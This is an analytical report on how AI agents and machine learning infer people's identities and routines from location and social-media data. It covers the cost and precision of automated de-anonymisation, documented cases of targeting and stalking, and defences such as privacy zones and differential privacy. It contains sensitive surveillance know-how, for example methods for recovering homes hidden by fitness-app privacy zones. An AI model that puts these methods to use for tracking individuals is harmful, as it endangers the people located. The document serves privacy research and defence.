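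The agent also found many more facts than the human experts, who found an average of 15 per person, all of them correct. It found 96 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 93% of them correct, and 70 with GPT-4o, 92% of them correct. Each correct fact cost about 30 times as much from a human as from the agent running on Gemini. But most of those facts concerned careers, achievements and online accounts, and someone who wants to know when a house is empty needs only a few facts about the occupants' routines.

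In a second test, on volunteers from more varied backgrounds, the agent found that one person's weekday posts were tagged at cafés near a workplace in one city, while the weekend posts came from another city. It inferred a weekly commute and the location of the family home, and the volunteer confirmed both. Chen and colleagues describe only one such case, so it isn't clear how often posts reveal a routine.

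The saving in human attention may be more important. An expert who spends 18 minutes on one person can't work on anyone else during that time, whereas Thees and colleagues' automated analysis ran unattended on four traces at a time and finished all 43 in a day.

### Checking the answer

Agents check some of their own work. The Swiss software looked for independent confirmation of each name, and the $2.24 includes the cost of that check. Any wrong name that remains has passed it, so catching the error takes better evidence or a more careful reader.

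How many wrong names remain depends heavily on who is in the file. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who can be identified, T is the share of those people the software names correctly, and M is the share of them it names incorrectly. F is the share of everyone else to whom it gives any name.

The Swiss software correctly named 18 of the 25 fully identifiable people and misnamed none of them, so T is 72% and M is zero. It also named one of the 18 people who were not fully identifiable, so F is 1 in 18. Suppose somebody runs the same software on 1,000 traces, at a total cost of $2,240, and these rates hold.

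| Share of people who are identifiable | Right names | Wrong names | Cost per right name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58%, as in the study | 419 | 23 | $5.35 |
| 10% | 72 | 50 | $31 |
| 1% | 7 | 55 | $311 |

At 10%, precision falls from 95% to 59%, even though the software hasn't got any worse. At 1%, most of the names are wrong.

The figures in the wrong-name column are very uncertain because they depend on a single error. One error in 18 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%. In the 10% case, the software could therefore produce anywhere from one to 250 wrong names, in addition to the same 72 right ones.

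An attacker can cut the number of wrong names by keeping only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues tested software that matches two halves of the same Reddit user's history. They calculated that if only one person in 10,000 had a match, one version would still find about 9% of those people at 90% precision. The test was too small to confirm that precision, which allows roughly one false match per million people without a match. The researchers tested about 5,000 such people. The software must have made no false matches among them, but the real rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which would put precision below 2%.

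Checking names by hand can easily cost more than generating them with software. If a person spent 15 minutes on each of the 19 names in the Swiss study, at $50 an hour, checking would cost about $240, compared with $96 for the software. In the 10% case, checking all 122 names would raise the cost per correct name from $31 to $52. Chen and colleagues checked roughly 8,000 facts by hand for one tool, and they give that labour as the reason they tested only 30 people.

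### Acting on it

A burglar who knows that Ruth swims on Tuesdays still has to travel to her street, get into the house and avoid arrest. A stalker still has to be there in person, and a police force still has to send officers. Machine learning does little to make any of this easier, although a good forecast can prevent a wasted trip.

Acting against someone from a distance, such as by posting their address or sending a threat, already cost almost nothing. Machine learning may make messages more persuasive. Casoria and Romano's software predicted how each participant would rank several personalised approaches, and it identified the person's first choice about 52% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. They didn't test whether any of the approaches would have fooled anyone.

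### What cheapness changes

Most obviously, an attacker can watch more people at once. Bankston and Soltani illustrate this with the roughly 3,000 GPS trackers the FBI was using when the US Supreme Court ruled on them. Following that many people by car would take 15,000 agents on duty at all times, more than the 13,785 the FBI had in total. Because agents work 50-hour weeks, the FBI would need about 50,000 of them.

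Naming people has become cheaper in a similar way. If an analyst took an hour per trace, naming everyone in a file of a million phones would take 385 working years and cost $50 million. At the Swiss price it would cost $2.24 million, and with 1,000 runs at a time it would take 12 days. Few attackers would want a million names. Most would first use simple counting to pick out the interesting traces, then name a few hundred of those for about $2.24 each. Acting on the information is no easier than before, but that now protects people less, because someone who can burgle only one house a week can choose it from a much longer list.

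The price may be higher at that scale. Thees and colleagues note that the directory sites their agents used have defences against automated visitors, and 43 runs were too few to show how much those defences would matter.

Less skilled attackers also gain, though it is harder to say how much. Building the Swiss software took some expertise, but Thees and colleagues expect AI programming tools to keep reducing the amount needed. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the purpose-built agent did much better than any tool an ordinary user could just switch on. GPT-4o with ordinary web search and reasoning found nine facts per person, compared with 70 when the same model ran inside the agent. Several commercial "deep research" products were wrong about half the time or more. All of these models are now old, and using current ones probably takes less expertise.

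Attackers can also run open-weight models on their own computers. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026), a study of AI agents that fill in surveys, points out that each extra run then costs no more than the electricity. A computer that draws 500 watts uses about 15 cents of electricity an hour at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. Thees and colleagues think mid-sized open models could plausibly handle the more structured steps of their method on ordinary hardware. The attacker would save two dollars, but it matters more that no company would hold a log of the searches.

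Cheap identification also endangers people whom nobody was looking for. When identifying someone took an analyst an afternoon, the analyst had a reason to get it right. An attacker who spends $2 and doesn't check the result loses almost nothing if it is wrong, while the person wrongly identified gets the visit or the accusation. Even very accurate software makes such mistakes when it collects many facts. Casoria and Romano's system was right about 98% of the items it extracted, yet 29% of the participants reported incorrect data in their profiles.

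### Whether data access is the real bottleneck

Thees and colleagues argue that the human effort of linking a trace to a name used to protect people in location files. Lermen and colleagues similarly argue that language models find the clues to an anonymous account's owner that a skilled investigator would find, at a lower price. A sceptic can reply that the hard part is getting the data, which both studies assume the attacker already has, and that cheaper analysis doesn't help an attacker who has no location data on Ruth.

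An attacker who wants to find one particular person is usually limited more by how many people the data covers than by how accurate the software is. Suppose the target is Ruth, a broker's file covers one phone in ten in her town, and the software names 72% of the identifiable people in it. The chance of finding her is about 7%. Perfect software would raise this only to 10%, while doubling the file's coverage would raise it to 14% with the same software.

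Limited access to data also hinders the search for a name. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy exploited data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles, social media companies restricted automated access to their sites. Casoria and Romano had to collect their data through logged-in accounts. They argue that such restrictions are increasingly fragile, because language models can extract facts from pages in almost any format and many Instagram, X and TikTok accounts are public by default. But their test covered only two sites and 14 willing participants. The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* found that a group of studies on automated collection had used only English-language material on the open web, and that none had tried encrypted platforms or deliberately falsified pages.

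The sceptic's argument is much weaker when the attacker already holds a large file and doesn't mind which of the people in it become victims. Brokers give away samples, so the data can be free, and before machine learning the main expense was the analyst's time. Automated identification therefore most helps attackers with plenty of data and few staff, such as a small intelligence service, a criminal group with a broker's sample, or a company that collected the locations for some other purpose.

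## Documented cases of harm and misuse

An attacker who works out somebody's routine rarely leaves evidence of how they did it. A burgled family finds a broken window, and a driver stopped by police hears only about an alleged traffic offence. The public cases therefore vary in what they prove. In a few, officials or court records describe software that analysed people's movements. In many more, the attacker used a routine without needing such software. In the rest, a victim, politician or reporter suspects automated analysis but can't prove it.

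### The killing of Ali Khamenei

On 28 February 2026, an Israeli air strike in central Tehran killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and several top security officials. The Irish Times' *Years of surveillance, minutes of execution* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times investigation, cites two people familiar with the matter as saying that Israel had hacked nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras years earlier. One camera showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Algorithms added details to files on the guards, including their addresses, duty hours, routes to work and, most importantly, whom each usually protected.

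Kang and Mednick (2026), in *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent*, reported a similar account for the Associated Press from an intelligence official and a second person briefed on the operation. Only the second person mentioned algorithms, and that account is so close to the Financial Times' that the two may have shared a source. All of these sources were anonymous and may have had reasons to play up the cameras' role, such as frightening Iran's leaders or drawing attention away from informants.

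Senior Israeli officials described a classified AI platform that searches hacked data, including data from street cameras and payment systems, for clues to Iranian leaders' lives and movements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* (2026). ABC15's *Hacked traffic cameras* quotes an Israeli source who called the wider system an AI-powered "target production machine".

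It is less clear how much the software contributed to the strike itself. Israeli officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer that they had watched Khamenei's meetings with his closest advisers for much of the previous year. The group met almost every week, though not always in the same place. The meeting on 28 February was moved from the evening to the morning, so an attack timed for the evening would have missed it, but Israel learned of the change and adjusted its plans.

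The Financial Times' sources said that hacked cameras and phone networks showed officials heading to the meeting, but that the CIA had more concrete information from a human source. *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also credits the CIA with learning where Khamenei would be. The software probably helped Israel learn the guards' habits and check other intelligence, but nobody has reported that it predicted the meeting. Khamenei also made himself easier to kill by meeting his advisers above ground. One interviewee told the Financial Times that he had two bunkers that Israel's bombs couldn't have reached.

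The same methods have failed against other targets. In early March, Israel bombed a building in Qom when it expected dozens of clerics to be there choosing Khamenei's successor, but they had met online. An Israeli defence official later said the aim was to stop the meeting, not to kill them. The Financial Times' *New AI espionage powers trigger Putin camera scare* describes a longer failure in Gaza, where Israel used tools including gait analysis to look for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar. Soldiers eventually killed him in what the military called a chance encounter. A drone had filmed him in his last moments, but his goggles and scarf kept him from being recognised.

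Killing someone at home or at work also endangers the people around them. The strike on Khamenei's compound reportedly killed his daughter-in-law and granddaughter.

### Russia's response

After Khamenei's death, Russia's security services shut down parts of the camera system that protects President Vladimir Putin and his closest aides, two people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times. This system is separate from the nearly 300,000 cameras used to monitor Moscow's residents. One of them said the protective system came back on only after engineers had tried to isolate it from the internet.

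Putin's spokesman didn't respond to the newspaper. But Alexander Bortnikov, the head of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, told regional security chiefs on 26 May that "backdoors" in Tehran's surveillance software had helped to locate the victims, according to Russian state news agencies. Bortnikov may have been relying on press reports, so his statement adds little to the evidence about Tehran, but it makes the Russian shutdown more believable.

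Other reported precautions may have a different cause. According to a leaked EU intelligence report described in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin has heightened security and limited travel amid coup fears* (2026), staff who work close to Putin can't use internet-connected devices or public transport. Officials have also put security cameras in the homes of his chefs, photographers and bodyguards. These measures would make it harder for staff to reveal Putin's movements, but the article links them to fears of a coup. If someone can break into the home cameras' network, the cameras could also expose the routines of the same kind of people Israel watched in Tehran.

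The Financial Times reports that Ukraine's intelligence services used phone locations to help assassinate senior Russian military officials in Moscow, but doesn't explain how they analysed the data.

### Bombing people at home in Gaza

The 2024 investigation *Lavender*, by Yuval Abraham of the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, describes two Israeli military systems based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The first, Lavender, used machine learning to score how likely residents of Gaza were to be militants, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people. The second, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked marked men and alerted officers when they entered their family homes, which the air force then bombed, usually at night.

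The officers said that a target was easiest to find at home. His wife and children were there too. According to Abraham, hours could pass between the alert and the strike without anyone checking that the man was still inside. If he had left, the inference that he was home was out of date, and the strike could harm everyone else in the building. One officer recalled bombing houses and killing families when the target was not there.

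The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, and said that its software only helped analysts, who had to check each target themselves. The six officers who described the system were anonymous, but they had direct experience, so their account is better evidence than a second-hand description of an operation from one or two people. Their account of "Where's Daddy?" shows that the system was automated, but not that the tracking needed machine learning, since software could send an alert simply by detecting that a phone had reached a known address.

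### Drivers stopped because of their routes

The US Border Patrol uses software to pick out drivers whom nobody previously suspected. The evidence for this is stronger than for any of the military cases. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, draws on interviews with eight former officials with direct knowledge of the programme, thousands of pages of court and government documents, and messages between agents and Texas police.

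An algorithm flags vehicles by where they came from, where they were going and which route they took, and Border Patrol agents then inspect the results. The Border Patrol's parent agency told Congress about a system for "identifying travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". Tau and Burke couldn't find out how the algorithm defines an odd route. If agents are interested in a car, they may ask local police to stop it for a traffic offence, which hides the real reason from the driver.

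In 2022, Alek Schott drove from Houston to Carrizo Springs in southern Texas, spent the night in a hotel, went to a business meeting with a colleague and drove home. Sheriff's deputies from Bexar County stopped him at the Border Patrol's request, held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. One deputy accused him of drifting over a lane line. Dashcam footage contradicted this, and the deputy later admitted it wasn't true, according to Stanley, the ACLU analyst.

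Schott sued, and a federal jury found the county liable on 28 September 2026, according to *Federal Jury Strikes Down Texas Sheriff’s Surveillance-Driven Traffic Stop Program* (2026), a press release from the Institute for Justice, the law firm that represented him. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centred on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether the Border Patrol may analyse people's journeys. The software's part in the case is also somewhat uncertain. Court records show that agents knew about the hotel and the colleague, so they probably had more than plate readings, and the records don't make clear whether an algorithm or an agent first noticed Schott.

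A mistaken suspicion can be expensive even when it never leads to a charge. In February 2025, Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo was driving a truck of packages from families in South Carolina towards the Mexican border when police stopped him in Kingsville, Texas, for driving 50 miles an hour in a 45 zone. The Border Patrol had asked for the stop. Officers questioned him about his route and found no contraband, but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually stopped trying to seize the cash and the vehicle. The employer estimated that clearing the driver's name and recovering the trailer cost $20,000 in legal fees.

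The case of Grace Knowles, a woman in her twenties from Virginia, is based on her own account to Stanley. In September 2025, an officer pulled her over just after she left New Orleans on a road trip, supposedly for spending too long in the left lane. He later told her that he saw "suspicious travel patterns" when he scanned her plate. He invited her into his car and showed her a map of the United States with circles where she had been. Clicking on a circle brought up a photograph of her number plate. He said he was with the FBI.

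Stanley concludes that a surveillance system had flagged the woman's travel as suspicious before the stop, and thinks the Border Patrol programme may have been behind it. Her account is detailed, and the Texas records document similar stops. But she is the only source, and Stanley doesn't name the officer's unit or the software. The officer's words, as she remembers them, also fit the simpler explanation that he looked at the map and decided for himself that her trip was strange.

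Nobody has published a reliable count of how often suspicions based on plate-reader patterns are right. One former agent told Tau and Burke that the programme found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official from another area knew of no successful seizures based on plate patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". All three spoke from memory about different places. The Border Patrol's parent agency says it uses plate readers to identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, within the law and under strict policies.

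### Police officers who tracked people they knew

Other police misuse involves only typing in a number plate. In 2023 the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, used Flock's plate readers to search for his former girlfriend's car 164 times and her new boyfriend's car 64 times over about four months. Local media reported the searches in 2024, citing findings from the state commission that licenses police officers. In 2022, police arrested a lieutenant in nearby Kechi for using the same kind of system to follow his estranged wife.

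The cameras use machine learning to read plates, but each officer could find a pattern himself by reading the list of sightings. He already knew whom he wanted to follow and what car they drove. These cases are among the best documented because the system logged every search, whereas a former partner who drives past the house leaves no such record.

Police can use the same searches against critics. The Daily Economy commentary *He Wrote an Op-Ed. Then Police Tracked Him* describes how police in Kansas used plate readers to track a man who had criticised them in the *Kansas City Star*. They also suspected him of putting up posters against the immigration authorities a few days before the column came out, so it is unclear from this account whether the column or the posters led them to track him.

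### Joggers, bodyguards and patrols

A fitness app can publish a routine that would otherwise take days to observe. In January 2018, Nathan Ruser, an Australian student, noticed that Strava's public map of exercise routes showed the outlines of military bases in Syria and Afghanistan, where few people except foreign soldiers used the app. Although the map combined data from many users and named none of them, it showed which paths soldiers regularly ran.

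*StravaLeaks*, a 2024 investigation by the French newspaper *Le Monde*, looked at individual accounts and identified 26 American, 12 French and 6 Russian bodyguards who protected their countries' leaders and shared their runs publicly. Some had gone running near a hotel before the leader arrived, which could reveal where he was going to stay. The guards in Tehran had also given away the person they were guarding. But the reporters used published routes and ordinary investigation, and they didn't report that anyone had attacked a leader this way.

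In July 2023, a gunman shot and killed Stanislav Rzhitsky, a former Russian submarine commander, while he was running in Krasnodar. CNN and other news organisations found an account in his name on the fitness app Strava that showed his runs in the area. The killer may have learned his route from the app, but could also have learned it by watching him.

Iran seems to have used people to get the same sort of information. The Financial Times report on Khamenei's death cites Israeli prosecutors who say that Iran mapped a prominent Israeli politician's jogging route by bribing Israeli citizens. Kang and Mednick cite Israeli media reports that Hamas hacked security cameras in southern Israel before its attack on 7 October 2023 and used them to monitor army patrols. Neither account mentions automated analysis, and a small team can watch all the footage from a few cameras near a fence.

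Owners of such cameras may not realize that their cameras matter to anyone. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine* describes a poultry farmer in northern Israel who found that the settings of the camera above his chicken coop had changed to Arabic.

### Stalking and bought personal data

Most stalkers who use technology get the victim's location directly. For *Police Records Show Women Are Being Stalked With Apple AirTags Across the Country* (2022), the journalist Samantha Cole reviewed 150 reports from eight American police departments that mentioned AirTags, Apple's coin-sized trackers for lost property. In 50 of them, a woman had called the police because her phone warned her that someone else's tag was moving with her. Half of those women strongly suspected a man they knew, such as a former partner, of planting it. A stalker who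 plants a tag already knows whose location it records. Because the figures cover only women who received a warning and went to the police, they can't show how common this kind of stalking is.

Data brokers contributed to violence long before language models existed. In 1999, a young man in New Hampshire paid an online information broker to find out where Amy Boyer, a former classmate, worked. He waited outside and shot and killed her as she left. The state's Supreme Court set out these facts in a 2003 ruling on a lawsuit by her mother. Her workplace address was enough for him to find her because he could expect her to leave at the end of the working day.

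In July 2020, a lawyer went to the New Jersey home of the federal judge Esther Salas, killed her son and wounded her husband. Salas later wrote in the *New York Times* that the lawyer had put together a file on her that included her routes to work and the church she attended. He seems to have compiled this pattern of life alone and by hand.

In June 2025, a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home, after shooting another legislator and his wife at theirs. An FBI affidavit describes notebooks belonging to the man prosecutors charged, one of which listed 11 websites that sell or publish people's details. This is good evidence that he was interested in such sites, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, supplied the addresses. The attacks happened in the middle of the night, when anyone would expect most people to be home.

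The attacker in Minnesota needed to know only a home address, and the attacker in New Hampshire only a workplace. Neither had to predict a victim's movements more accurately than common sense allows.

### Phones of US personnel in the Iran war

In the military cases from Tehran and Gaza, sources described an analysis that someone had carried out. There is good evidence that people tried to track the phones of American personnel in the Middle East, but very little about what they did with any results.

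The Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) describes data from a research project called Mobile Surveillance Monitor. The data show that phone networks in the region blocked a wave of requests for the locations of particular phones just before the war and in its first days. Two security experts thought the requests looked coordinated. Gary Miller of Citizen Lab, who reviewed the data, linked at least some of them to an Iranian phone company. Because the requests were blocked, the records don't show that anyone found the phones.

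Separately, an anonymous US official told the newspaper that actors linked to Iran had used advertising data to track phones in Iraqi Kurdistan. US Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, had told Congress on 14 April 2026 that it had received "multiple threat reports" about adversaries using commercial location data "to target or surveil" its personnel. Senator Ron Wyden's *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* published that answer and treats it as confirmation. *Iran War Shows Adversaries Can Exploit Big Data, Too* (Sherman, 2026) calls this the first known activity of its kind. However, a threat report may be only a warning, and surveilling personnel is very different from aiming a missile at them.

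Iran and its allies hit several hotels during the war, injuring some American contractors and personnel. A US official told the Financial Times that any claim that data tracking played a significant role in attacks was "a departure from the facts". The military has an interest in saying so, since members of Congress from both parties accuse it of failing to protect its people's phones. But the official may well be right, because Iran could have identified the hotels in other ways. One of them, the Crowne Plaza in Manama, had several contracts with the US defence department that are listed in a database of government spending. Some personnel had posted hotel reviews, and Iran could also have used human spotters. L'Orient Today's *Iran allegedly tracked US phones in the region during the war* notes that no specific case directly links an attack on American troops to phone tracking.

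Even if someone did use advertising data to find a hotel, they may not have needed machine learning, because a simple count would show many American phones in the same building every night.

Ynet's *US troops may be ordered to surrender phones* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the head of Central Command warned that photographs and videos posted by troops and journalists could help Iran check the accuracy of its strikes and plan new ones. Personnel in Jordan could be ordered to hand in their phones. The warning concerned where missiles had landed and had little to do with anyone's routine.

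### Suspicious stops and burglars' drones

People who suspect that software singled them out often have no way to check. Reason's *Was It a Coincidental Traffic Stop or AI-Powered Surveillance* (2026) describes a driver, Ferranti, who is convinced that a sheriff's office stopped him because of predictive software. Joshua Windham, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, looked at the plate-reader records. He thought they were consistent with an officer looking up the car by hand or an alert for a car on a police list, but that the records alone couldn't show whether prediction was involved. His caution is somewhat more credible because his organisation campaigns against plate readers.

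The evidence that burglars scout houses with drones is weaker still. British newspapers carried warnings about this in 2015, after Suffolk police said they had received at least one report of it. Most people who fly drones over houses aren't burglars, so a resident who sees a drone before a burglary may be wrong to connect the two. A drone found in a burglar's possession with footage of the victim's home would be better evidence, but it wouldn't show that software had analysed the footage, because a person can see at a glance that a driveway is empty.

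In 2026, somebody found a hidden camera outside a home in San José, California. Whoever plants such a camera can see when the residents leave, without having to infer it from other data.

In February 2025, federal prosecutors in Florida charged seven Chilean men over burglaries at the homes of professional athletes, who were typically away at games at the time. Whoever committed them appears to have relied on published team schedules.

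### Whether attackers need machine learning

These cases strongly support the objection that attackers do not need machine learning. None of the stalkers, killers or burglars described here is known to have used it to work out a routine. They watched their targets, planted a tracker, paid for an address or looked up a date.

In *Understanding Decisions to Burglarize from the Offender's Perspective*, Kuhns, Blevins and Lee (2012) surveyed 422 people in American prisons for burglary. Only about 12% said they typically planned their burglaries in advance, while 41% said they most often acted on the spur of the moment. Burglars who choose a house the same day have no use for weeks of location data. The survey may miss some of the more careful burglars because it covered only those who had been caught.

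Other burglars do prepare. Wright and Decker (1994), in *Burglars on the Job*, interviewed 105 active burglars in St Louis and found that most usually had a target in mind before they set out. They had watched the place, knew the people who lived there, or had a tip from someone who knew them. Machine learning inference might help these burglars, but they already had easy ways to learn a resident's routine.

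A burglar with a forecast would also still need to check that nobody is home. Even a burglar who knew that Ruth, the hypothetical dental hygienist, swims on Tuesdays would be wise to ring her bell before breaking in, and ringing the bell works just as well at a house the burglar knows nothing about. The forecast is more useful if loitering in her street would attract attention, or if she owns something so valuable that the burglar wants to rob only her house.

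The objection is much weaker for organisations that collect more data than their staff can look at. Watching a million hours of video would take 500 people a year, at 2,000 hours each. A government could afford that, but most of what they found would already be out of date. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Kang and Mednick that people who hacked cameras used to have to do "the real work of figuring out where the person was" themselves.

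During the war, Iran and Israel each hacked security cameras in the other country, but people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Iran got limited use out of them because it couldn't process the constant stream of images. The comparison is rough, since the two countries also differed in their aircraft, informants and years of preparation, but it suggests that access to the cameras was much less useful without software to process the images. Raz Zimmt, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI had let Israel use data that was always available "but was previously impossible to process".

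The American traffic stops show that software can also join sightings from several cities and pick out one overnight trip among those of millions of drivers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. One former Border Patrol official compared the programme to a more sophisticated version of agents' old hunches about which cars looked like smugglers', but an agent beside a road can have a hunch only about the cars that pass. Simple watching couldn't have put Schott under suspicion unless somebody already had a reason to follow him from Houston.

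Criminal use is also harder to detect than government use, so the lack of confirmed cases is limited evidence that it doesn't happen. The Sedgwick searches came to light because Flock's system logged them, and the Border Patrol's methods emerged through lawsuits, former officials and records requests. A criminal who analyses a free location file at home creates none of these records. Police who catch him with stolen jewellery can charge him without asking how he knew the house was empty.

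## Technical protections and how well they hold

Protections can interrupt the inference at any stage, from when a phone records a location to when someone uses a search to identify the person. Early protections are usually the most reliable, because nobody can buy, steal or analyse data that was never collected.

### Phone settings

iPhones and Android phones let users give an app only their approximate location. On Android this means an area of about three square kilometres, roughly what one mast covered in Song and colleagues' phone records. A weather app works just as well with it, but a navigation app doesn't. The setting hides which house someone lives in, but it may not hide their timetable. If the home, surgery and swimming pool of Ruth, the hypothetical dental hygienist, all lie in one such area, the app learns almost nothing about her Tuesdays. If they lie in three, it still learns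 when she comes and goes.

Collecting locations less often gives limited protection. *Analysis of Location Data Leakage in the Internet Traffic* (2018) found that phones leaking a location about every six hours, with data covering only 20% of the time, could still expose more than 70% of people's regular places, weighted by importance.

Another option is to keep the location history on the phone, as Google now largely does. A company can't sell or hand over a history it doesn't hold. However, users may lose the history if they lose the phone, and other apps can still collect locations themselves. Someone who can unlock the phone can also still read the history.

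Brokers use a phone's advertising identifier to link location points from different apps and days. Users can reset it, but brokers can easily connect the new identifier to the old one if the phone keeps sending precise locations. If Ruth resets hers on a Sunday, one identifier disappears from her house and another appears there, then shows up at her surgery on Monday morning. Deleting the identifier, which Android allows, or refusing apps access to it, which iPhones allow, works better because it leaves brokers with no shared code to match, though an app can still attach its own. Advertisers and apps funded by advertising lose the most from these protections.

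### Fitness-app privacy zones

A privacy zone hides the part of a published route that lies within a chosen distance of a place such as the user's home. For *Analysis of Privacy Protections in Fitness Tracking Social Networks*, Hassan, Hussain and Bates (2018) collected 21 million public Strava posts from one month and found that 16.5% of users had such zones.

The zones had a simple geometrical flaw. Every route stopped at the edge of a circle with the home at its centre, and three points on a circle are enough to locate the centre. Hassan and colleagues concluded that 84% of the people with zones were giving away the places they wanted to hide, rising to 95.1% among moderately and highly active users. Seeing through a zone doesn't even take software. Mink, Yuile and colleagues (2022), in *Users Can Deduce Sensitive Locations Protected by Privacy Zones*, asked people to guess the hidden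 place from a map. With the most common zone size and only three routes to look at, 68% of the guesses fell within 50 metres, according to FreeMove's *How much privacy do “Privacy Zones” provide?*

After Hassan and colleagues reported the flaw, the companies made changes such as allowing larger zones and moving the circle's centre a random distance from the home. *A Run a Day Won't Keep the Hacker Away* (Dhondt, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) then showed that the apps still leaked information by publishing a route's full length while hiding part of it. If a run is 1.86 kilometres long and the map shows only 1.5, the runner covered 0.36 kilometres inside the zone. The hidden stretch has to follow streets, so several runs that leave the zone in different directions are consistent with only a few starting points.

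Dhondt and colleagues tested this attack on 1.4 million Strava activities and found the protected place for up to 85% of privacy zones. They still found it for 55% when the zone's radius was one kilometre. The attack worked best where streets were sparse, so a farmhouse would be easier to find than a terraced house in a dense town like Ruth's.

Rounding the published distances was the best of the six remedies the researchers tried, but it hides the small differences that runners use these apps to compare. Creating a new privacy zone around the same place can make that place easier to find, because it gives the attacker a second set of clues. The researchers told the companies about the problem, but SoS-VO's *Popular Fitness Apps Leak Location Data Even When Users Set Privacy Zones* later reported that it was still largely unresolved.

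Zones hide the route only from other users, so a former partner who still has Ruth's password would see all of it. Strava also appears to include the hidden stretches, without names, in its public map of popular routes, according to Canadian Cycling Magazine's *Strava Heatmaps might be giving away more information than you think*. Even removing the map may not be enough. *You Can Run, But You Cannot Hide* (2019) describes how a route's elevation profile can reveal its location.

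### Differential privacy

Organisations that publish movement data have mostly tried to protect it by removing names, making places and times less precise, or disguising the map. People's movements stay distinctive without names, even in fairly imprecise data, and a disguised map keeps the shape of the city, as in the Japanese dataset. None of these methods guarantees any particular level of privacy, so publishers find out how weak the protection was only when somebody breaks it.

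Differential privacy does come with a guarantee. It is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one record. A method M that includes some randomness is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on any single record. δ is a small allowance for cases in which that limit fails. Suppose δ is zero, ε is 0.1, and someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth's record is in the data. Whatever the publisher releases, that person can become at most 52.5% sure that it is, or 73% sure if ε is 1.

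The usual way to protect a traffic count is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. If 1,000 people cross a bridge at eight in the morning, ε = 0.1 gives an error of about ten people, which a planner would hardly notice, but the same noise would make a count of three people useless.

The guarantee covers one record, so what it protects depends on what the publisher treats as a record. If a record is a single crossing, each of Ruth's crossings is protected, but her habit of crossing every morning may not be. If she appears in 100 of the published counts, protecting all of her movements requires 100 times as much noise, which here makes the noise as large as the count itself. *Privacy Evaluation of Generative Models for Trajectory Generation* (Bouras, Kontopoulos and colleagues, 2026) warns that a poor choice of record can undermine even a correct implementation. It also notes that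 some published methods for movement data rest on faulty proofs and don't provide the protection claimed for them.

### Adding noise to a home location

Ordinary differential privacy doesn't suit a person who wants to find a nearby restaurant. Their location is the only record, so the app would have to send much the same thing wherever they were. Andrés, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Geo-Indistinguishability*, proposed a weaker condition that makes nearby places hard to tell apart but lets distant ones differ. A method K that turns a true location into a reported one is ε-geo-indistinguishable if, for any two places x and x′ and any region Z,

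Pr[K(x) ∈ Z] ≤ e^(ε × d(x, x′)) × Pr[K(x′) ∈ Z]

where d(x, x′) is the distance between the two places. K can meet this condition by moving the true location in a random direction, with a probability density that falls off exponentially with distance:

density at z = (ε² / 2π) × e^(−ε × d(x, z))

The average distance moved is 2/ε, and the chance of moving no further than r is 1 − (1 + εr)e^(−εr).

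Andrés and colleagues' main example sets ε to ln 4 / 200 ≈ 0.0069 per metre, so the probabilities of reporting any given point from two places 200 metres apart differ by a factor of at most four. If Ruth's phone used this setting at home, it would report a point 289 metres away on average. The point would be within 390 metres of her home 75% of the time and within 690 metres 95% of the time. An attacker who thought Ruth equally likely to live in either of two houses 200 metres apart could become at most 80% sure of one after seeing the report.

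A single search requires little extra data. To show all the restaurants within 300 metres of the user with 95% reliability, the app has to request all those within 990 metres of the false point and discard those farther away from the user. In Paris, that meant downloading about 318 extra kilobytes.

But Ruth's weather app reports her location at night about 42 times in three weeks. If it adds fresh noise every time, the false points scatter evenly around her house, and their average lies close to it. Together, n reports use n × ε of the privacy budget, which is the total ε someone is willing to accept. The table shows both sides of this trade-off for the example's ε.

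| Reports from home | Average error when an attacker averages reports that each have 289 metres of noise | Average noise each report needs to keep the total within the original budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 metres | 289 metres |
| 10 | About 100 metres | 2.9 kilometres |
| 42 (three weeks) | About 48 metres | 12 kilometres |
| 730 (a year) | About 12 metres | 211 kilometres |

A weather app could still work with 12 kilometres of noise, but few other apps could. After a year, even the weather app would give forecasts for the wrong part of the country.

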